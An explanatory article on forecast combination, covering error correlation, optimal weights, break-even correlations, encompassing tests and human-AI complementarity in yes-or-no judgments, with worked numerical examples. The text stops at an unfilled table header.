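# Error correlation and why a less accurate predictor can still improve a combined forecast

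## What do forecast error and error correlation mean?

Forecast combination means merging two or more predictions of the same outcome into one, most simply by averaging them. Statisticians and economists developed the technique when they had several forecasts of the same figure and did not want to rely on just one. It also matters outside economics, because many decisions now involve two predictions, one from an algorithm and one from a person. For example, a judge deciding bail has a risk score, and a radiologist reads a scan that software has also analyzed. In many of these settings the algorithm alone predicts better than the person, which raises the question of why the person's prediction should be used at all.

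One reason to combine human and statistical forecasts may be that people resist a hybrid less than an algorithm alone, as Mellers, Lu and McCoy suggest in their review of the debate over the two methods. A hybrid can also be more accurate. If the person and the algorithm make errors on different cases, or in opposite directions on the same case, averaging their forecasts removes some of the error of each, and the average can be closer to the truth than the better of the two. Whether it is depends on a few quantities that anyone with a record of past forecasts can compute.

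### Measuring a miss

Suppose an algorithm forecasts that a museum will have 104 visitors on Monday, and 100 people turn up. The *forecast error* is the forecast minus the outcome, here +4. A forecast that is too low has a negative error. Over the next three days the algorithm's errors are −4, +4 and −4.

*Bias* is the average error. The algorithm's four errors average to zero, so it has no bias over these days, even though it was never right. A forecaster with errors of +6, +2, +5 and +3 has a bias of +4. Bias is the easiest fault to correct, at least if it is stable. Subtracting 4 from each of this forecaster's forecasts would reduce the errors to +2, −2, +1 and −1.

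High and low misses cancel in the bias, so accuracy needs a different measure. The *mean squared error* (MSE) is the average of the squared errors, which for the algorithm is 16. Its square root, the *root mean squared error* (RMSE), is in the same units as the forecast, and here it is 4 visitors. Squaring gives large misses extra weight. A forecaster who was exactly right on three days and 8 visitors out on the fourth would also have an MSE of 16, although the misses would add up to half as many visitors as the algorithm's. The MSE equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors around that bias. For the biased forecaster above, the MSE is 18.5, of which 16 is squared bias and 2.5 is variance.

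Squared error treats overestimates and underestimates of the same size as equally bad, but one may matter more to the person using the forecast. A guide to forecast verification from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the example of fog at airports. Forecasting fog too often may be justified when missing it has serious consequences, yet squared-error scores penalise this heavily. So a low MSE shows that a forecast is accurate, but accuracy is only part of what makes a forecast useful.

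Many forecasts give the probability of an event, such as rain or a missed court date. The *Brier score* is the mean squared error of these probabilities, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of an 80% chance of rain scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and 0.8² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 regardless of what happens.

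A forecaster is *calibrated* when the forecasts match the average outcome of the cases in which they are given. For example, it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. A calibrated forecaster isn't necessarily accurate. In a town where it rains on half the days, someone who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be rainy. A colleague who says 90% on half the days and 10% on the rest is just as well calibrated if it rains at those rates, and has a Brier score of 0.09.

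### When misses cancel and when they coincide

These measures describe one forecaster at a time, but to combine forecasts we also need a measure that describes a pair of forecasters. Suppose the museum also asks three members of staff, Anna, Boris and Clara, for their forecasts. The table gives each forecast with its error in brackets.

| | Visitors | Algorithm | Anna | Boris | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
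| Monday | 100 | 104 (+4) | 106 (+6) | 106 (+6) | 94 (−6) |
| Tuesday | 120 | 116 (−4) | 114 (−6) | 126 (+6) | 126 (+6) |
| Wednesday | 90 | 94 (+4) | 96 (+6) | 84 (−6) | 84 (−6) |
| Thursday | 110 | 106 (−4) | 104 (−6) | 104 (−6) | 116 (+6) |
| MSE alone | | 16 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Error correlation with the algorithm | | | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| MSE of the average with the algorithm | | | 25 | 13 | 1 |

Anna, Boris and Clara each miss by 6 visitors every day, and each has an MSE more than twice the algorithm's. But averaging the algorithm's forecast with Anna's makes it worse, averaging it with Boris's makes it better, and averaging it with Clara's removes nearly all the error. A manager who ranked forecasters by accuracy alone would have no reason to prefer any of the three, or to keep any of them once the algorithm was running.

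They differ in their *error correlation* (ρ), the correlation between two forecasters' errors on the same cases. When neither forecaster is biased, ρ is the average product of their errors on each case, divided by the product of their RMSEs. If either is biased, the bias is subtracted from that forecaster's errors before calculating the products and RMSEs. Anna errs in the same direction as the algorithm every day, so every product is +24, and dividing by 4 × 6 gives a ρ of 1. Boris errs in the same direction as the algorithm on two days and in the opposite direction on the other two, so the products cancel and ρ is 0. Clara always errs in the opposite direction, so ρ is −1.

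Clara is an unrealistic example. In *Forecast combinations*, a review of more than fifty years of research, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) note that forecasts would ideally fall on opposite sides of the truth but rarely do, because forecasters draw on overlapping information and use similar methods. Boris is more instructive because he misses in the same direction as the algorithm half the time and still improves the combined forecast.

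Error correlation is different from correlation between the forecasts themselves. Across the four days, Boris's forecasts and the algorithm's have a correlation of 0.99 because both go up when more visitors come, but their errors have a correlation of zero. Combining two sets of forecasts that look nearly identical on a chart can therefore still improve accuracy a good deal, which you can see only by comparing the forecasts with the outcomes.

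Error correlation also doesn't reflect a bias that both forecasters share, because the calculation subtracts each forecaster's bias. If the algorithm and Boris both had a bias of 4 visitors too high, the average of their forecasts would have the same bias, whatever the value of ρ.

### Formulas against experts

The case against asking the person is old and strong, and its classic statement is *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), by the psychologist Paul Meehl. Meehl called a prediction clinical when someone thinks over the evidence and reaches a judgment, and statistical when a formula or table turns the evidence into a number. In one study he reviewed, Sarbin compared the two methods for predicting the first-term grades of 162 freshmen at the University of Minnesota. A clerk entered each student's school rank and college aptitude score into an equation. Counsellors, most of them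 with doctorates, had those two figures plus further test scores, an eight-page personal record and an interview with the student. Among the women, the correlation between predicted and actual grades was 0.70 for the equation and 0.69 for the counsellors; among the men, it was 0.45 for the equation and 0.35 for the counsellors.

According to the excerpts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl counted 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strict the inclusion criteria are. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the expert or better. He was cautious about generalizing this result because nearly all the studies predicted one of three things: success in training, a return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis. Grove and Meehl (1996) later reported in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic)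 Prediction Procedures* that the one exception's statistics were inflated and that it should have counted as a tie.

By then Grove had gathered 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The two authors called a result decisive if the gap was at least as large as that between hit rates of 50% and 60%. The formula was decisively better in 64 studies, the two were roughly level in 64, and the clinician was decisively better in 8. In most of them the clinician had all the formula's information and more. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the full report of the same meta-analysis, put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. Depending on the analysis, clinicians were substantially more accurate in only 6% to 16% of studies, and they did relatively worse when the evidence included a clinical interview.

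The finding has held up, within limits. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) defends it with a new theoretical argument and says it applies to problems with a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data.

These studies compare how accurate each predictor is alone. Anna, Boris and Clara would all be less accurate than the algorithm by the same margin, so that comparison does not settle whether a person's forecast is worth having. Grove and Meehl harshly rejected the reply that one can simply use both methods. If the equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts that he will do poorly, they argued, the school cannot both admit him and reject him. This is right about the decision but less convincing about the forecasts, because a school that has a number from each source can average the numbers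 before deciding. The same article also allows a skilled clinician's rating to be used in a formula as one more input.

The oldest comparison that Grove and Meehl cite, Burgess's 1928 study of parole in Illinois, shows a faint sign of such complementary errors. For each prisoner, Burgess counted how many of 21 background factors were favourable. Predictions of success on parole were right 76% of the time when based on this count, and 85% and 80% of the time when made by two prison psychiatrists. Predictions of failure were right 69% of the time for the count, against 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists were worse overall, but apparently better when they predicted success. This is weak evidence, because the psychiatrists skipped an unknown number of doubtful cases, while the count included them all.

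### The airline forecasts of 1953

Bates and Granger (1969) observed in *The Combination of Forecasts* that statisticians and businessmen with two forecasts of the same event tend to find out which is better and discard the other. They thought this unwise for anyone who wants the best possible forecast, because the discarded one nearly always contains some useful independent information. It may be based on variables left out of the other forecast, or on a different assumption about the form of the relationship between the same variables. They added that a difference in form alone does not always make the combined forecast more accurate than the better of the two.

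Their example was the number of miles flown by airline passengers in each month of 1953. One set of forecasts came from exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives the recent ones more weight. The other came from the Box-Jenkins method, which fits a model to the way a series depends on its own past. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, reprint the monthly errors. The mean squared errors were:

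| Forecast | MSE |
|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 196 |
| Box-Jenkins | 188 |
| Simple average of the two | 150 |

The average of the two forecasts had an MSE 20% below that of the better one. Averaging helped in months like July, when exponential smoothing was 24 too high and Box-Jenkins was 10 too low, so the average was only 7 too high. It made no difference in November, when both were 12 too high. Averaging reduced the MSE over the year even though the two forecasts missed in the same direction in seven of the twelve months and their errors had a correlation of about 0.55.

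Twelve months of a single series is limited evidence. The two methods were also nearly equal in accuracy, so this is a mild test of how much a less accurate forecast can add. Exponential smoothing forecasts were on average 4.75 too high, and Box-Jenkins forecasts about 2.2 too high. Without those biases, the accuracy ranking reverses, and exponential smoothing has the smaller error variance, 174 against 183.

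Averaging these forecasts was not new either. Clements (2017) points out that Barnard had done it in 1963, and that Bates and Granger's advance was to let the weights vary and to choose them optimally, using a formula that includes the error correlation. In *Combining forecasts*, a bibliography of over 200 items, Clemen (1989) goes back further, to Laplace in 1818 and to a 1924 experiment in which Gordon asked people to order objects by weight. The averaged orderings were at least as accurate as the best individual's. Psychologists argued about the reason for some twenty years before concluding that it was statistical and had nothing to do with the psychology of groups. Clemen also covers the research that Meehl's book prompted, and reports nearly unanimous findings that combining forecasts improves accuracy, whether they come from judgment or from models.

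### Who sees what first

Unlike a second model, a human forecaster can see the first model's forecast and revise their own in response. Exponential smoothing, for example, produces the same forecast whatever the Box-Jenkins forecast is. In a *human-first* workflow, the person records a judgment before seeing the model's output, while in a *model-first* workflow they see the output first.

The order could matter because people's later judgments tend to move towards a number they have already seen, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Suppose Boris had seen the algorithm's forecast each morning and moved his own halfway towards it. His errors would have been +5, +1, −1 and −5. His MSE would have fallen from 36 to 13, so he would have looked like a much better forecaster, but his error correlation with the algorithm would have risen from 0 to about 0.55. Part of his forecast would have come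 from the algorithm, so a manager who treated it as a separate opinion would be counting the same evidence twice.

Meehl's book already contained a model-first result, from a study by Melton in which fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 freshmen. Counsellors who knew the formula's prediction tended to do slightly worse than the formula itself, though the difference was of borderline significance. Those who predicted poorly on their own did as well as the good predictors when they had the table of formula predictions.

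## When does a less accurate forecast improve the combined one?

Averaging with Boris improved the museum's forecast and averaging with Anna made it worse, although both were less accurate than the algorithm by the same margin. Those averages gave each forecast half the weight. Anyone who knows how accurate two forecasters are, and how their errors correlate, can choose better weights. The weaker forecast is then worth including if its best weight is above zero.

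Suppose a model forecasts the daily visitors to a larger museum. Its errors have a standard deviation (SD) of 10 visitors, and a human's have an SD of 15. Neither forecaster is biased, so each SD equals the forecaster's RMSE. The algorithm and staff at the first museum had RMSEs of 4 and 6, which is the same ratio, so the best weights at a given error correlation are also the same.

### Finding the best weight

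Give the human's forecast a weight of w and the model's forecast the rest, 1 − w. The error of the combined forecast is then the same weighted average of the two errors. If m is the model's error SD and h is the human's, the variance of the combined error is

V = (1 − w)²m² + w²h² + 2w(1 − w)ρmh

The first two terms come from each forecaster separately. They fall quickly when two forecasters share the weight, because the weights enter as squares. The third term depends on ρmh, the covariance of the errors, which is positive when the two tend to miss in the same direction. Collecting the powers of w gives

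V = m² − 2w(m² − ρmh) + w²(m² + h² − 2ρmh)

The last bracket is the variance of the gap between the two forecasts. It is positive unless the forecasts always differ by the same amount, so V follows a U-shaped curve as w changes. At w = 0 the curve is at m², the model's own error variance. Setting the slope to zero gives the lowest point, which is at

w* = (m² − ρmh) / (m² + h² − 2ρmh)

and the variance there is

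V* = m²h²(1 − ρ²) / (m² + h² − 2ρmh)

These are Bates and Granger's results, in the form given by Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*. For the model with an SD of 10 and the human with an SD of 15, they produce the following values:

| Error correlation (ρ) | Best weight on the human | RMSE of the combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 8.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 9.33 |
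| 0.5 | 0.14 | 9.82 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.8 | −0.24 | 9.76 |

With the best weight, the combined RMSE is never above 10, because a weight of zero would leave the model's forecast unchanged. Wang and colleagues note that, for any number of unbiased forecasts, the combination with the best weights has an error variance no greater than that of the best single forecast. This is not guaranteed for other weights. Because the curve is symmetric about w*, the combination beats the model alone for any weight between 0 and 2w*. At ρ = 0 that range extends to 0.62, so a simple average, which uses a weight of 0.5, would help. At ρ = 0.5 the range stops at 0.29, so a simple average would make the forecast worse.

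When two forecasters are equally accurate, the best weight is one half each, and the error variance falls to (1 + ρ)/2 of what either has alone. Combining them therefore helps at any error correlation below 1, whereas a less accurate forecaster stops helping at a lower correlation.

### The break-even correlation

The denominator of w* is positive, so the sign of the weight depends only on whether m² is greater than ρmh. Dividing both by mh gives the condition for a positive weight:

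ρ < m/h

A less accurate forecast can improve the combined one only if the error correlation is below the better forecaster's error SD divided by the weaker one's. Here the SDs are 10 and 15, so the break-even correlation is 10/15, or 0.67.

If the model starts with all the weight, moving 1% of it to the human reduces the model's contribution to the error variance from 100 to 98.01. The human's own error variance adds only 0.01² × 225, or about 0.02, and the covariance term adds 2.97ρ. The total is below 100 as long as ρ is below about 0.66, and this limit approaches 0.67 as the shifted weight gets smaller. Whether the human should get any weight therefore depends mostly on how much of the model's error the human repeats, while the human's separate noise affects how much weight is worth giving.

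Inaccuracy alone therefore never rules a forecaster out. The break-even correlation is 0.5 for a human with an error SD of 20 and 0.25 for one with an SD of 40. But the possible gain shrinks as the human's error SD grows. If the errors are uncorrelated, the best combination removes 31% of the model's MSE when the human's SD is 15, 20% when it is 20, and 6% when it is 40. Even with an SD of 15, if the human's errors correlate with the model's at 0.5, adding the human's forecast lowers the RMSE by less than 2%, which may be too little to justify asking.

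In the airline forecasts of 1953, the two methods were almost equally accurate once their biases were removed, so their break-even correlation was about 0.98, far above the actual correlation of 0.55.

### Negative weights

Above the break-even correlation, the best weight for the human's forecast is negative, and the RMSE starts to fall again. At ρ = 0.8 the weights are −0.24 for the human and 1.24 for the model, so the combined forecast moves away from the human's. If the model forecasts 100 visitors and the human forecasts 110, the combined forecast is about 98.

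This makes sense if the human tends to make the same mistakes as the model, but larger. On average, the human's error is ρh/m times the model's, which at ρ = 0.8 is 1.2 times. When the model is 10 too high, the human is typically 12 too high. So a human forecast above the model's is a sign that the model is also too high. At the break-even correlation, the multiple is exactly 1, and the gap between the two forecasts doesn't indicate which way the model has missed.

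Anna is the extreme case. Her errors were always 1.5 times the algorithm's, so her best weight is −2 and the algorithm's is 3. On Monday, three times the algorithm's 104 minus twice Anna's 106 gives 100, the correct value, and the same calculation works on the other three days. Someone who knew this pattern could use her forecasts to eliminate the error.

Few people would rely on a negative weight. Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, note that negative weights can put the combined forecast outside the range of the individual ones, which some decision makers might find unreasonable. They also warn that when errors are highly correlated, the weights are extremely sensitive to small changes in the correlations. In the running example, increasing ρ from 0.8 to 0.9 changes the best weight from −0.24 to −0.64. If someone uses −0.24 when the correlation is really 0.6, the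 RMSE is 10.62 visitors, which is 0.62 worse than ignoring the human. Had the correlation been 0.8, the same weight would have improved the RMSE by 0.24.

One remedy Clemen and Winkler tried was to move any combined forecast that fell outside the range of the individual forecasts back to the nearest one. With two forecasts, this means giving the human no weight whenever the formula would give a negative weight, which happens here when the error correlation is above 0.67.

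### What bias changes

The formulas above assume that neither forecaster is biased. Bias increases the combined MSE by the square of the combined bias, which is (1 − w) times the model's bias plus w times the human's. Subtracting each forecaster's bias beforehand or adding an offsetting constant to the combination removes this term, and the formulas then apply unchanged.

If the model is unbiased and nobody corrects the human's bias, the break-even correlation stays the same, but the human forecast should get less weight. For example, at ρ = 0, a human bias of 10 visitors lowers the human forecast's best weight from 0.31 to 0.24 and raises the combined RMSE from 8.32 to 8.74.

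An uncorrected bias in the model is more misleading, because it can make a human look useful just for being biased the other way. Suppose the model is 5 visitors too high on average, the human is 5 too low, and ρ is 0.67. These biases raise the human's best weight from 0 to 0.22, and including the human lowers the RMSE from 11.2 to 10.7. But subtracting 5 from every model forecast would lower the RMSE to 10 without the human.

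Something similar happened in another of Bates and Granger's examples, the yearly output of the British gas, electricity and water sector from 1950 to 1965. Clements describes a later re-analysis in which a straight-line trend had an MSE of 16.5, about three times the exponential trend's 5.3. Yet a combined forecast that gave the straight line a weight of 0.16 had an MSE of 4.9. The straight line's forecasts were on average 2.1 points too low, and the exponential's were 1.1 points too high.

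The re-analysis then corrected each forecast by the average of its own past errors. The exponential trend alone now had an MSE of 4.8, slightly better than the earlier combination, and the best weight on the straight line became −0.22. Once their averages are subtracted, the errors printed by Clements have a correlation of about 0.76, well above the break-even value of 0.58. So the straight line had seemed to help because it offset a bias that a simple correction could have dealt with. These weights were chosen with hindsight from only sixteen forecasts, but the example is a good reason to correct for bias before concluding that a weaker forecast adds information.

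### What the human has to know

The best weight, w*, is also the slope in a regression of the model residual on the gap between the human's forecast and the model's, which makes it easier to see what a useful human contributes. The *model residual* is the outcome minus the model's forecast. The numerator of w*, m² − ρmh, is the covariance between the residual and the gap, and the denominator is the variance of the gap. A weight of 0.31 means that, on average, the outcome lies 31% of the way from the model's forecast towards the human's.

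If the model is calibrated, the condition becomes simpler still. The proof has three steps:

1. The human gets a positive weight exactly when the model residual has a positive covariance with the gap, which is the human's forecast minus the model's. This covariance equals the residual's covariance with the human's forecast, minus its covariance with the model's forecast.
2. A calibrated model's residuals average zero at every level of its forecast, so the residual's covariance with the model's forecast is zero.
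3. That leaves only the residual's covariance with the human's forecast. The human therefore gets a positive weight exactly when the human's forecast correlates positively with the model residual.

The human's forecast has to be higher, on average, when the model's is going to be too low. The model has to be calibrated for this, but the human doesn't have to be calibrated or accurate. Suppose the model's forecasts are too close to the average, so that when it predicts 10 visitors above the average, the true figure is typically 20 above. Its forecasts then correlate with its residuals, and so would the forecasts of any human who roughly follows the model, even one with no further information. The right correction would be to move the model's forecasts further from the average.

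If a judge draws forecasts at random from a hat, with the right average, the judge's best weight is zero because the draws are unrelated to the model residual. The judge's errors are still correlated with the model's. If an unexpected crowd arrives, the model's forecast is too low by the size of the surprise, and the judge's error includes the same surprise. The covariance of the two errors is exactly m², so their correlation is m/h, which is the break-even correlation however inaccurate the judge is. For example, a judge who knows nothing and has an error SD of 15 has an error correlation of 0.67 with the model.

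A second forecaster can disagree with the model and still add nothing to it. This is true of a judge who gives the long-run average every day, and of one who copies the model's forecast and adds random noise.

Uncorrelated errors are also harder to achieve than they may seem. With a calibrated model, the human's forecast rises on average by 1 − ρh/m visitors for each visitor by which the model's forecast falls short. This is a quarter of a visitor at ρ = 0.5 and 0.55 at ρ = 0.3. At ρ = 0 it is a full visitor, so the human's forecast has to account, on average, for the model's entire error, with unrelated noise added. A human whose errors are independent of a calibrated model's therefore has a good deal of information that the model lacks, and total ignorance doesn't produce independent errors.

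The human can improve the forecast by knowing something correlated with the missing cause, even without knowing the cause itself. In *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*, Clements and Harvey (2006) study a rival forecast based on a variable that has no effect of its own on the outcome. The rival gets no weight if the main model includes everything that matters, however closely the two forecasts are correlated, but it does get weight if the model omits a cause that is correlated with the rival's variable. If the museum's model has no data on cruise ships, for example, an attendant who has seen the crowded cafés could improve the forecast without having heard about a ship in the harbour.

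### Testing whether the weaker forecast adds anything

Economists say that one forecast *encompasses* another when the best weight on the other is zero, in the terminology of Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1998), in *Tests for Forecast Encompassing*. According to Clements, Granger and Newbold argued in 1973, before the term was in use, that an economic model should not get much credit for merely being more accurate than a mechanical extrapolation of past data. The extrapolation should also add nothing when combined with the model. When comparing formulas with experts, an encompassing test would show whether the less accurate method can still improve the combined forecast.

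Chong and Hendry (1986) developed such a test in *Econometric Evaluation of Linear Macro-Economic Models* for checking large models of the economy. It regresses one forecast's error on a rival forecast to see whether the rival can explain that error. When the forecasts come from a calibrated model and a human, this directly tests whether the human's forecast correlates with the model's residual.

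The Economics Network's *Forecast encompassing tests as a means of forecast comparison* illustrates the method with 112 quarters of artificial data. One forecast has an MSE of 8.81 and the other 0.17. The accurate forecast helps to explain the inaccurate one's errors, but the inaccurate forecast does not detectably help to explain the accurate one's, so it looks redundant. The MSEs alone could not show this, because a much less accurate forecast can still have a positive best weight.

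Another version of the test regresses the outcome on both forecasts without restricting the weights. A further version requires the weights to add up to one, as in the derivation above. Clements and Harvey show that these and the Chong-Hendry version can give different results about whether a forecast is redundant, but their conditions for redundancy are the same if the model is calibrated. The same reasoning applies to probability forecasts judged by the Brier score, since that is also a mean squared error, but plain yes-or-no answers need separate treatment.

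Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold found that the usual regression test can be unreliable when the errors don't follow a normal distribution. One of their alternatives is easy to calculate by hand. For each case, you subtract the human's error from the model's and multiply the result by the model's error. The average of these products estimates m² − ρmh, the numerator of the best weight. For Boris the four products are −8, 40, 40 and −8, which average 16. The last step is to test whether the average is far enough above zero, given how much the products vary.

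Four days are too few to tell whether the human adds anything. If the errors are normal with SDs of 10 for the model and 15 for the human, and the cases are independent, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs roughly 30 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the human's contribution at ρ = 0, about 55 at ρ = 0.3, and about 180 at ρ = 0.5. So a short record that shows no significant contribution is weak evidence that the human has nothing to add.

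Forecasts made several periods ahead are also harder to test, because their errors overlap in time and the test has to allow for this. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated the standard calculation with eight forecasts, each made six periods ahead. In over 40% of the simulations, the estimated variance was negative, which is impossible for a true variance, so the test gave no result.

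### Several judges who share errors

If adding one human's forecast to the model's improves the combined forecast a little, adding several humans' forecasts might improve it more. The extra improvement depends on how strongly the humans' errors correlate with each other and with the model's.

Take n judges, each with an error SD of h, and let r be the error correlation between any two of them. The error variance of their average is

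h² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

As n grows, the second part disappears and the first part stays. The average of k independent judges would have a variance of h²/k, so the n correlated judges are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. However large the panel gets, this number never exceeds 1/r. At a correlation of 0.5, an unlimited number of judges is worth two independent ones, and at 0.8 it is worth 1.25. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, established this kind of limit and described the upper bounds as "remarkably low".

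More sophisticated weighting doesn't remove the limit. When every judge is equally accurate and every pair has the same error correlation, equal weights are optimal. *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* (Elliott, 2011) also covers a more general case, in which each error consists of a part common to all forecasters and an individual part. If the individual parts have no strong common pattern, the combined forecast's MSE approaches the variance of the common part as the panel grows, under both equal and optimal weights.

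Elliott expects forecasters' errors to have a common part because nobody can foresee certain shocks and forecasters tend to see similar information. He compared the US economic growth forecasts of 1,229 pairs of participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running survey of economists. Only one pair had a negative error correlation, and few had correlations below 0.4. At a correlation of 0.4, combining any number of equally accurate forecasters would reduce error no more than combining 2.5 independent ones.

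The table shows results for a panel of judges added to the model, assuming that each judge's errors have an SD of 15 and a correlation of 0.3 with the model's errors and 0.5 with every other judge's.

| Judges in the panel | Worth in independent judges | RMSE of the panel's average | Best weight on the panel | RMSE combined with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15 | 0.23 | 9.33 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 13.0 | 0.31 | 9.11 |
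| 5 | 1.67 | 11.6 | 0.38 | 8.90 |
| 20 | 1.90 | 10.9 | 0.43 | 8.74 |
| No limit | 2 | 10.6 | 0.45 | 8.68 |

Expanding the panel from one judge to five gives the combined forecast about two-thirds of the improvement it would get from expanding the panel without limit. Even an unlimited panel is less accurate than the model, but it gets almost half the weight.

Enlarging the panel doesn't help if the judges have nothing to add to the model's forecast. Averaging removes the judges' separate noise, but it leaves the covariance between their errors and the model's unchanged. If each judge is exactly at the break-even correlation, the panel's best weight is zero at any size. Harvey and Newbold (2000), in *Tests for multiple forecast encompassing*, extended the encompassing test to several rival forecasts at once, so it can be used to check a real panel. They applied it to forecasts of British growth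 and inflation.

When judges do have information that the model lacks, a simple average of their forecasts can underuse it. Clements explains this with Granger's 1989 argument. Suppose a model forecasts 100 visitors, and two judges have all the information used in the model. One judge also knows that a school party has booked and forecasts 106. The other has seen a favourable newspaper review and forecasts 104. Their average is 105, which includes only half of each judge's adjustment for private information. Someone who knew both facts would forecast 110.

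Twice the judges' average minus the model's forecast gives that figure. The model has a weight of −1, which prevents the shared starting point from being counted twice, so the result is correct here even though it is above all three forecasts. The calculation depends on the judges having separate private information. If both had heard about the same school party and forecast 106, the calculation would give 112, but the best forecast would still be 106.

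## Can a weaker judge help when the answers are only yes or no?

Many judgments are yes-or-no answers. A doctor reports that a scan shows a fracture or that it doesn't, and software reading the same scan may do the same. Suppose the software is right on 90% of scans and the doctor on 80%, and their errors are independent. The doctor's answer then generally adds nothing to the software's, whereas if both gave unbiased numerical forecasts, uncorrelated errors would guarantee the doctor some weight.

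The model and the doctor disagree on 26% of the scans. On 18% of scans the model is right and the doctor is wrong (0.9 × 0.2), and on 8% the doctor is right and the model is wrong (0.1 × 0.8). The model is therefore right in 69% of the disagreements. When the two agree there is nothing to decide, so the best rule is to always follow the model. Anyone who settled the disagreements by looking at the scans again would have to be right in more than 69% of them to beat the model.

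A lower error correlation would not change this. Each judge's accuracy is the share of scans that both judges get right plus the share that only that judge gets right, so the 10-point gap in accuracy is also the gap between the 18% and the 8%. A different correlation would raise or lower both of those shares by the same amount. The more accurate judge is therefore always right in most of the disagreements, so there is no break-even correlation when the judges give only yes-or-no answers.

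Averaging two numerical forecasts can partly cancel their errors, as it did for Boris and the algorithm on two of the four days at the museum. But "fracture" and "no fracture" have no midpoint, so combining two opposite answers means choosing one of them.

The model is right 97% of the time when the doctor agrees with it and 69% of the time when the doctor disagrees, so the doctor's answers do contain information. Reporting these two probabilities instead of 90% for every scan would improve the Brier score from 0.090 to 0.075. But both probabilities are above 50%, so the yes-or-no answer is still the model's.

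This changes if the doctor is much more reliable when giving one answer than the other. Suppose half the scans show a fracture, and the doctor misses 40% of the fractures but never reports one that isn't there. The doctor's accuracy is still 80%, but if we follow the model except when the doctor reports a fracture, we are right 93% of the time.

A second doctor can help too. If two doctors, each right 80% of the time, make errors independently of each other and of the model, a majority vote of the three is right on 92.8% of scans. When both doctors contradict the model, they are right 64% of the time. But a correlation of only about 0.22 between the doctors' errors removes the advantage over the model alone, because both doctors are then wrong on 7.5% of scans instead of 4%.

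### What confidence adds

Now suppose there is one doctor, who also says whether they are sure. The doctor is sure on half the scans and right on 97% of those, and right on 63% of the rest, which still averages 80%. Following the doctor when sure and the model otherwise gives

0.5 × 97% + 0.5 × 90% = 93.5%

against 90% for the model alone. This assumes that the errors are independent, so that the model is equally accurate in both halves. If the doctor is sure about the easy scans and these are easy for the model as well, the gain is smaller. With a model that is right on 97% of the scans where the doctor is sure and on 83% of the others, there is no gain at all.

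People who feel sure are often right less than 97% of the time. In an online experiment in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), participants who were 100% sure of an answer were right 81% of the time. If the doctor's sure answers were also right 81% of the time, the same rule would be right on only 85.5% of scans, which is worse than ignoring the doctor. Whether the rule helps depends on how often the doctor's sure answers have been right in the past, and how often the model was right on the same scans.

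The model's confidence can be just as useful. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, examine a method by Kerrigan and others that uses Bayes' rule to combine a model's probabilities with a human's answer that has no probability attached. Suppose the model gives a 70% chance of a fracture and the doctor, who is right 80% of the time on either kind of scan, reports none. The probability that there is a fracture and the doctor misses it is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the probability that there is no fracture and the doctor is right is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The chance of a fracture is now 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24), or 37%, so the combined answer changes to no. This doctor can change the combined answer by disagreeing whenever the model's confidence is below 80%.

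A calibrated model that is 97.5% confident on four-fifths of the scans and 60% confident on the rest is right 90% of the time overall. Deferring to the doctor on the uncertain fifth raises this to 94% if the doctor is still right on 80% of those scans. Kerrigan's method also assumes that, once the true answer is known, the model's probabilities give no further information about what the human will answer. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this assumption fails as the model approaches the best prediction that the visible features allow, and that the combined probabilities become increasingly miscalibrated.

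### A graded score behind each answer

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed account of how confidence and correlation interact. In the study, 145 people made 28,997 classifications, sorting distorted photographs into 16 categories such as bear, boat and oven. Each of the 1,200 photographs was shown at four levels of distortion, and people rated their confidence in each answer as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks classified the same pictures and gave a probability for every category.

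In their statistical model, a person and a network each have a hidden score for how well each category seems to fit the picture. The scores vary randomly from picture to picture but are higher on average for the correct category, and the distance between the averages determines how accurate the judge is. The *latent correlation* is the correlation between the person's and the network's scores for the same category, after accounting for the correct answer. The researchers could read the network's scores directly from its probabilities, but had to infer the person's scores from the chosen category and the confidence rating. After estimating all these quantities on pictures with known answers, they used the model to find the most probable category for new pictures.

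The same paper derives a formula for the accuracy of a pair. For two possible answers it becomes quite simple. Convert each accuracy into a z-score, the point on the standard normal curve with that share of the area below it. An accuracy of 90% gives 1.28 and an accuracy of 80% gives 0.84. If z_M is the model's z-score, z_H is the human's and ρ is the latent correlation, the pair's z-score is given by

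z² = (z_H² + z_M² − 2ρz_Hz_M) / (1 − ρ²)

This is the formula for the best combination of two numerical forecasts, with each error SD replaced by 1/z. The break-even correlation therefore has the same form as before. The human's score adds something, with a positive weight, if

ρ < z_H/z_M

Adding a human to a model that is right 90% of the time gives these results:

| Human's accuracy | Pair's accuracy at ρ = 0 | Pair's accuracy at ρ = 0.33 | Break-even latent correlation |
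|---|---|---|---|
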